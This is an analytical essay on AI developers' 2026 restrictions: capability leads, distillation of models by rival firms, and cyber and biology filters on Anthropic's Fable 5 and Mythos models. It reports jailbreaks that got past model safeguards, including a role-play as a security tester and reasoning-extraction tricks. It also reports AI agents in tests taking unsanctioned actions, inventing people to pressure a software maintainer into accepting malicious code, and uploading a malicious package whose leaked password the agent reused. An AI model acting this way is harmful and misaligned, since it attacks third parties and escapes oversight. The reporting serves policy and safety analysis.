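Under this reasoning, how cautious the leader is depends on the developers behind it. But in the new policy, Anthropic also promises to use a lead to slow down. If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

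Anthropic could keep this promise for years without having to delay anything, because the conditions for a delay are hard to meet. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic did not think Fable 5.2 had reached that level, although METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's research comes close. Clear evidence that no competitor is near may be harder to obtain, since the best American models are so similar in capability.

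The policy now requires more of Anthropic if it thinks the risk from models like its own is high across the industry and uses competitors' behavior to justify going ahead. It must publish an analysis of those competitors and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. This makes the comparison easier to criticize, but it doesn't give Anthropic the information it lacks about its rivals.

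### The evidence of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

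The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The six weeks are mainly for improving security and alignment, which could make the next model safer even if it arrives on schedule, and the estimate does not measure that benefit. But if the delay barely postpones the company's progress, the company also loses very little of its capability lead.

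Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how little this was. The AI Futures Project took it more seriously. Lifland writes that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the rule would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the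 previous model, which is only slightly worse.

A two-week waiting period would use up about a sixth of a three-month lead, which is a small but real sacrifice. The waiting period is also the more relevant of the two measures, because it restricts the same use of a model that Anthropic restricted for its customers in June.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that outsiders can check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company decides for itself which research counts as capability work. The blog also points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. Outside checks may improve, because Anthropic has begun to give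 outside evaluators access similar to employees', and Amodei plans for them to verify such commitments.

Anthropic may have given up more of its lead in an earlier decision. Tech Trenches quotes a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, this is the best evidence that the company will give up a lead for safety. But it mainly gave up a lead in the market, since a developer that holds a model back from customers can still use it internally to build the next one.

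There is also evidence that Anthropic wants to extend its lead. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, quotes another passage written for investors, in which Anthropic claimed that its accelerated development was "strengthening our leadership position".

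The nonprofit led a public statement against Anthropic the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also alleges that the company has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates.

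The number of signatures isn't strong evidence that Anthropic will waste its lead. Mint notes that some signatories want AI to advance more slowly and others want it to advance faster, and the second group may not accept that careless development is a grave danger. The passages from the prospectus are more informative, because Anthropic wrote them for investors, who want to know what the company will do with its advantage. Together with the November measures, they suggest that the company will use a small part of its lead to be careful and most of the rest to move faster.

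### When the leader keeps using its own model

Jeremy Howard objected to the limit on Fable 5 because Anthropic kept using its model for the frontier research it denied to others. If helping people build frontier AI is dangerous, the company with the best model and the most experience using it seems the most obvious one to stop. A defender of the limit can answer that the leading company's use is less dangerous because the company takes more precautions, and that this use also extends its lead.

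A developer can lengthen its lead and still leave the public with less time, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without help from the new model, the leader would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and its follower in 16. By using the model for its own research, the leader gets there in 8 months. It also restricts the follower's use of the model and takes other steps to protect its methods, which delays the follower to month 18. The lead has grown from 4 months to 10, but the dangerous capability arrives 4 months earlier. The public loses time if the leader presses on, and gains time only if the leader stops for more than 4 months when it reaches the capability.

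Simon Willison quoted a counter-proposal that reverses the restriction, so that only the leader would abstain from using its model for frontier research. This would stop the leader from compounding its advantage, which appeals to people who fear concentrated power more than careless rivals. But it would backfire if the followers are careless. In the example, the model cuts the leader's time by a third. If it did the same for the follower, the follower would reach the dangerous capability in under 11 months, while the leader would need 12 without the model.

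Restraint by everyone would avoid both problems. Amodei wants a law that makes all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Nobody would have to decide which company deserves to lead. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so it would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk expects restrictions on computing power or automated research to use up only part of that lead.

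A restriction on customers has other drawbacks, which fall on people other than the leader. For example, the limit on Fable 5 threatened to slow some safety research, and in the race model a restriction that makes rivals more hostile can increase the danger. If a rule for everyone gains a similar amount of time with fewer of these drawbacks, the restriction is harder to justify. Until such a rule exists, a developer can still argue that its own restriction is better than nothing.

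### What would have to be true

The argument could succeed for a particular restriction under certain conditions. The restriction would have to slow developers who are less careful than the leader and spare those who can show comparable safeguards. The leader would have to say what it will do with the extra months and why that work will reduce the danger from the follower's model as well as its own. It would also have to commit, in a way that outsiders can check, to stopping at a specified capability, since otherwise a longer lead may only bring the danger forward. The benefit of the time gained would also have to outweigh the research lost and the hostility caused.

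The chance that several uncertain premises all hold can be much lower than the chance that any one of them does. Suppose someone is certain that careless development is dangerous and gives each of the other four premises an 80% chance. If the four are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.8^4, or about 41%. The true figure may be higher, since a company that is more careful than its rivals is also more likely to use its lead to take more care. Even 41% might justify a restriction that burdens other people very little, because the harm it could prevent is so large.

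By these standards, the June limit on Fable 5 falls short mainly because Anthropic did not offer to lift it for a rival with equally good safeguards. Anthropic also did not say how it would use any time the limit gained, and its promise to delay development while in the lead depends on conditions that it did not think it had met. The limit is easier to justify against developers in countries whose governments might use AI to harm others, since Anthropic has more reason to doubt those developers' safeguards and an American law is less likely to restrain them.

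## Distillation: is stopping the copying of a model a safety measure?

American developers have accused several Chinese companies of copying their models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic restricts distillation in Fable 5, alongside help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The copied skill could be anything from writing malware to designing web pages, and it is hard to see how stopping a rival from copying web design skills makes the public safer.

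### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. Suppose a developer wants its student to program better. The developer sends the teacher thousands of programming problems, saves the answers and throws out any code that does not run. The student then goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it predicts each saved answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the student gave probability *p* to the token the teacher wrote, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the total penalty, which makes the student more likely to answer as the teacher would.

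A teacher's reasoning is especially useful because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. The teacher can also write new problems or grade the student's attempts, and the student can learn from the grades by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning.

Distillation can be cheap. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. But Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, and reported that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities.

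### Licensed use, paid use and fraud

Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts both this and distillation under a permissive license as authorized.

A customer might also pay for a model under its own name and train another model on the answers. This usually breaks the developer's contract, but Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that if Chinese companies were only paying for ordinary use, he would have little sympathy for American developers who wanted the government to act.

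Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a worse practice, in which resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen access keys. Some resellers also secretly record their customers' conversations with Claude and sell the transcripts to AI developers.

This fraud harms people even if the copied skills are harmless. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training. The requests included working passwords, internal company documents and camera footage of a person someone was tracking in Chengdu. The people in those files never agreed to this, so stopping the fraud protects third parties, but that doesn't show that stopping the copying itself would protect them.

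### The disclosures

In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed account, accusing three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic reported larger figures in September.

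| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

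The counts don't measure how much the companies' models learned from the exchanges, but they do make accidental or casual use very unlikely. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account.

Other campaigns were harder to spot. OpenAI disclosed on 30 September that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, mostly on two days in July. At about four requests per user, a per-user volume limit would have missed them. OpenAI did not say how often the requests succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. By November, it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according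 to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three American companies were also sharing information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms.

Moonshot denied in July making Kimi K3 by distillation. It told Chinese media that the model's gains came from changes to its architecture, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. This does not directly answer the charge that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, because it could have collected them without gaining much. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation is a standard technique, Reuters reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual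 property theft but made no firm commitments.

### The American government's response

In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorize sanctions against companies that extract models and create a public list of those companies, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day, the White House told federal agencies in a memorandum to share intelligence with developers and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The memorandum was not binding and announced no sanctions, The Next Web notes.

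The government became more specific in July, when it accused Moonshot of covertly copying an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounts to theft. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that accuses six companies and recommends countermeasures. But according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), as of mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation.

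### Property, national lead and danger

The companies and the government make three complaints about distillation, often in the same document.

One objection to distillation is that it takes intellectual property. American officials estimate that it costs the country's AI developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Developers bear that loss, not third parties, but records of harm from AI can still include such copying. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, counts the alleged copying as a harm because it violates intellectual property rights.

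Another complaint is that distillation erodes America's lead. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the acting director of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, urged companies to stop campaigns that "threaten to close the gap". Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips to maintain the American lead, wrote that distillation undermines those controls. Losing a national lead could hurt people outside the industry, depending on what the countries that catch up do with their models.

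The remaining complaint is that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards that restrain them in the original. Anthropic warns that unprotected models could help people develop biological weapons, and that authoritarian governments could use them for cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Only this complaint describes a path from the copied model to injured third parties. It requires four things to be true:

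1. The teacher has abilities that could seriously harm third parties, and its safeguards restrain them.
2. The student can acquire these abilities from the teacher's answers.
3. The student has weaker safeguards than the teacher.
4. People who would misuse the student can get it, and cannot get equally good help elsewhere.

### Do dangerous abilities carry over?

The safety case for stopping distillation depends on what the copied model can do. Anthropic judged that two of its weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, could not do expert-level biology research, so a model trained on their outputs could hardly learn to do it from them. The case is much stronger for models like Fable 5.

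Anthropic reports that in its own research, distilling a frontier model can help a student model reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible, because a student that learns to reason through long programming tasks has learned much of what it needs to find flaws in software. If the effect is large, training on many harmless answers can produce a dangerous model, but Anthropic did not publish the size of the effect.

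OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* describes a study in which OpenAI trained two versions of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw the answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a user sees. After supervised fine-tuning, the version with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training by reinforcement learning, it led only when the models could use the most computing power tested, and it did worse at lower levels.

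OpenAI takes the results to suggest that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of hacking skills, which is reasonable for attackers with plenty of computing power. But both students learned from the teacher, so the comparison does not measure how much hacking skill distillation adds. If a student can do nearly as well by learning from the output any customer can see, hiding the reasoning will prevent only part of the transfer.

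The security agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5 data. If they are right, Kimi K3's strong front-end coding and much weaker results on cyber tasks may mean that ordinary programming skill transferred more easily than hacking skill, or Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking.

Fable 5's cyber filter may be part of the explanation. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. So a filter on dangerous answers can also stop the copying of dangerous skills, although a determined copier will look for the model with the weakest safeguards.

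### Do safeguards carry over?

In February, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September it said that the safeguards do not transfer, but it gave no data for either claim.

Nobody can copy a developer's classifiers by collecting the model's answers, because the classifiers are separate from the model. A student model can learn the refusals that the developer trained into the teacher itself if they are in the training data, but a company that wants useful answers has a strong incentive to delete them first.

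Copying harmless answers can even weaken a student model's existing refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Llama 2, both already trained by their developers to refuse harmful requests, and trained them further on ordinary instructions and answers, including the Alpaca data. Both models then complied with harmful requests more often, although the data wasn't meant to have that effect.

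A teacher model can sometimes pass on a trait to a student model through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a teacher that favored owls generate strings of numbers, and a student trained on them came to favor owls too. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A Chinese company's model would therefore probably not pick up Claude's caution by training on Claude's answers about spreadsheets.

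GLM-5.2, whose refusals were weak in CAISI's tests, is consistent with this. The security agencies say that its developer, Z.ai, had copied billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. But the tests cannot separate the effect of distillation from Z.ai's own choices. Distillation does not automatically transfer safeguards, but a developer can add new ones by training the student model to refuse or by putting a classifier in front of it. The student is less safe only if its developer fails to do so.

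Whether people who would misuse the student model can get it depends mostly on how its developer releases it. If anyone can download the weights, a criminal can train away the model's refusals. But copying a model, like stealing its weights, adds little danger if equally capable models are already free to download.

### Lambert's doubts about the evidence

Lambert complained in June that Anthropic's claims about distillation were not transparent enough to be fully believable, in particular because Anthropic had not explained why it couldn't prevent the copying. He hypothesizes that reasoning models have a deep tendency to write out their reasoning, and that a developer could fully suppress it only by making the model far less intelligent. If he is right, companies that completely protected their models from copying would lose customers, and sanctions against Chinese companies would let American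 developers avoid some of that loss.

Anthropic's September report answers part of the complaint by giving dates, counts and a description of each company's methods. OpenAI almost eliminated one kind of reasoning theft in its own tests, which suggests that a developer can prevent much of the leakage, but it did not report whether this made the model any worse. Hiding the reasoning also disadvantages customers, who, as O'Shei points out, are charged for reasoning they cannot read. A student model can still learn from the answers, which a developer cannot hide if it wants to sell them.

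The companies have a good reason to keep some details secret. Anthropic caught one developer sending more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then using the successful tricks in a larger attack. With a list of what the filters catch, that developer would not have needed the tests. But this reason applies only to details about the defenses. Anthropic could publish how many of the copied exchanges concerned biology or hacking, or how much its own experimental student models improved, without helping anyone get past a filter. Outside researchers have even published a paper on stealing reasoning from several companies' models, after the companies acknowledged the problem and the attack stopped working.

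The government's evidence needs the same scrutiny. The security agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under a license that lets people train on its answers. As for the Fable 5 data in Kimi K3, Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving its strongest class of models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, not by Kimi's developer, Moonshot. These problems are a reason to be careful with the details, but they don't refute the main accusation, which rests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own records.

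### The charge of inconsistency

The companies making these accusations also learned from other people's work without asking. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions pirated books and articles scraped from the web. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Tom's Hardware also cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, trained its own model on answers from Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot.

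The charge seriously weakens the complaint about property. A company that defends training on a novelist's work without permission needs to explain why a rival should not be allowed to train on its model's answers. It can object to the false accounts and stolen cards, which are wrong whatever one thinks of copyright, but that is an objection to fraud rather than to training on the answers.

The charge of inconsistency is much weaker against the complaint about dangerous abilities. If a copied model would help someone grow a pathogen, it is just as dangerous whether or not the original developer pirated books. The inconsistency is at most a reason to ask for better evidence from a company that would profit from being believed.

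### Which measures the danger supports

Filters on dangerous biology and hacking have the clearest support as safety measures. They stop a student model from learning these skills directly, and they also stop a criminal who asks for help. They apply to everyone, so the developer does not have to identify distillers first. Zhipu's switch to less protected models is a reason for all developers to apply similar filters to every model with comparable abilities, including older ones.

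The danger also supports protecting the reasoning of the most capable models and investigating networks of false accounts, though less strongly, because this depends on how much general skill turns into dangerous skill. If Anthropic's unpublished results show a large effect, mass copying of even harmless answers could endanger the public, at least when the copier is likely to release a model without adequate safeguards. Sharing the signs of such campaigns with other companies is reasonable for the same reason, and it places little burden on ordinary customers.

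The danger does not justify a general ban on copying harmless skills. A firm that trains a small model to sort invoices or translate menus gives nobody a weapon. The danger also does not justify protecting a weak model whose abilities are already freely available. A developer may still want to forbid these uses, but then it is protecting its revenue. If the House bill's purpose were safety, it too would need more than evidence of copying. The Next Web quotes the bill's target as "improper query-and-copy techniques", which describes how a company copies but not what its model can then do.

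Secretly altering answers is also a poor fit. The agencies recommend that developers subtly change their responses to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security reports that the options include rerouting these users to a weaker model without telling them. A wrongly suspected customer could put worse code into a hospital's software and never know why it failed. The agencies also say that distillers already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures, so distillers are more likely to notice the change than wrongly suspected customers are.

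A developer mainly worried about missing safeguards could instead license its model's answers to companies that agree to add equivalent safeguards and let outsiders test the resulting model before release.

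## Measures that protect the public and also benefit the developer

A mixed measure reduces harm to third parties and also benefits the developer commercially. Filters on hacking and dangerous biology are one example. They protect the public, make the developer's model harder to copy, and reassure customers and governments.

The filter can still count as a safety measure even though it benefits the developer. An airline that maintains its aircraft well attracts nervous passengers, and the maintenance still prevents crashes. A restriction is also not necessarily about safety just because the developer gives something up for it. If the same airline sells tickets below cost until a new competitor goes bankrupt, it gives up a lot of money without making anyone safer.

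Developers' limits on who could use their models' most dangerous skills were controversial in 2026, as were Anthropic's proposals for laws that would burden its rivals as well as itself.

### Withholding Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times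 without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay 2.5 times the price it later charged for Fable 5.

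Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organizations. Everyone who runs the repaired software benefits, whether or not they are Anthropic's customers.

But somebody has to repair the flaws first. In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, the security engineer Niels Provos (2026) cites a Verizon report on flaws that attackers were known to exploit. In 2025, companies fully fixed only 26% of them, and the median fix took 43 days. Anthropic kept models of this class from the public for nine weeks. That was longer than the median fix took, but it did little about flaws that companies leave open for years.

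Other developers were also close behind. In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step cyberattack. AISI reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's next-best model. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. After that, withholding Mythos protected the public only to the extent that OpenAI's safeguards also held.

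### The limits on Fable 5 and the government's order

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it used filters to keep the model's most dangerous skills from the public. The cyber filters covered writing exploits and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. Anthropic reported in its launch post that Fable 5 made no progress on these tasks when testers didn't try to evade the filters. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly unlocks a model's forbidden abilities. They found none, although AISI made progress toward one.

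Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Fable 5's biology filter passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The company was worried about well-resourced groups as well as amateurs. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, though they had no specific training for the task. Researchers use such shells to deliver gene therapy, but the ability to predict how they assemble could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

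Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes the order as the administration's first requiring an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

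The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

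The Center for AI Safety explains that the government might worry even about a modest bypass because Anthropic itself had judged the unfiltered model too dangerous for the public. Fable 5 would be dangerous too if people could easily get around its filters. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to have good filters, since it lost almost three weeks of sales over a filter that the government did not trust. A developer whose sales depend on that trust needs a filter that works, rather than one that is merely broad enough to keep rivals out.

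### Evidence of danger to third parties

In December 2026, AISI published tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with up-to-date defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' only instruction was to take administrative control of the company's research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could complete, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

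The test was easier than a real attack. A setup error let the models reach internal systems directly, and no security staff were there to respond. The network was also small and unlike most companies' networks. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the latest models might well be able to break into some British companies' networks without human help.

AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the public version. It is still useful for judging the safeguards because it measures the ability they are meant to block, though not how reliably they block it.

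Other tests led to attacks on real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, in which agents had internet access and no cyber classifiers. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

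Anthropic (2026) reviewed four similar incidents in its own tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. This is good evidence that such filters can protect third parties, although it comes from the company that makes them. But limits on customers would have prevented none of these incidents, because authorized testers were running the models and had turned the filters off.

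People have also used models for deliberate attacks. CircleID's *AI system abused in China-linked cyberattack, says Anthropic* describes a campaign in which Claude carried out 80–90% of the work without direct human control. The attackers got around its refusals by telling it to act as a security employee who was testing systems. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. A separate classifier is useful in such cases because it can block a dangerous action even when a false story gets past the model's refusals.

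### Scarce chips, publicity and a moat

Anthropic may have had other reasons to restrict these models. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. Alberto, in *Fable is Back*, took this to mean that Anthropic was short of computing power. A shortage could also explain why so few organizations got Mythos Preview in April and why it was so expensive. But it doesn't explain the filters well, because passing a request for a web page to a smaller model saves just as much computing power as passing on a request for an exploit.

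Publicity is a more plausible motive. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the April announcement obviously self-serving and noted that few people could verify it. After Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* joked that the company was boasting about having more victims than OpenAI. But AISI did verify that Mythos Preview was better at simulated attacks than earlier models. If the danger is real, the restriction is just as useful even if the warning is also good advertising.

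Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google and Microsoft for security work, although both develop AI themselves. A company mainly trying to protect a capability lead would probably not have chosen them as early partners. Restricting access could still affect competition among security companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also partners, which gave them an early advantage over smaller security companies without access. Anthropic reduced this problem in October, when it let qualifying security professionals apply for three levels of access.

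*Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argues that Anthropic sincerely believes in its safety policies and that they also happen to be very good for its business. The essay's best example is Anthropic's decision, with Fable 5, to start keeping all business customers' traffic for 30 days to catch complicated attacks. The company promised not to train on this data, but the essay predicts that it eventually will because the data is so valuable.

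In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer, and it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until the system was ready. The company had probably been losing customers over its old policy of keeping the data itself, so the change doesn't establish that the policy was originally motivated only by safety. It does suggest that Anthropic's holding the data was not essential for safety.

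Limiting one company's model may also achieve little. Provos used older Claude models and GLM 5.1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, to find flaws like those Anthropic announced. The models ran in a harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. Schneier describes similar work by a company in Prague. These results suggest that part of the danger is already widespread, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy suggests that a better model still matters. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, so limits on the leading models can delay the spread of the newest skills by about that long.

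### OpenAI's criticism and its own limits

Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked the April restriction by comparing Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell people a bomb shelter for $100 million. He suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a smaller group, and said OpenAI would err toward broader release.

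About a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that finds software flaws, only to selected and vetted customers, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*.

In September, OpenAI said that Astra, its next general model, had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The company planned to release the model broadly but at first limited its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

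OpenAI adopted limits similar to Anthropic's. If Anthropic's restriction had been only marketing, OpenAI could have won customers by offering the same skills without limits, and its decision to imitate a competitor is hard to explain as a way of protecting Anthropic's lead. Both companies could have been trying to please the government, which had just shown that it could take a model off the market, but independent tests also found the danger.

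People outside the companies also judged these limits differently from the limit on AI research. Willison (2026) supported withholding the model in April, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, but two months later he wanted Anthropic to drop its limit on AI research altogether.

### The cost to biologists and security researchers

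When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic blocked nearly all biology requests, even though it expected this to frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic narrowed the filter in August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer fallbacks to a weaker model. Users could now get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. But requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional research and drug development.

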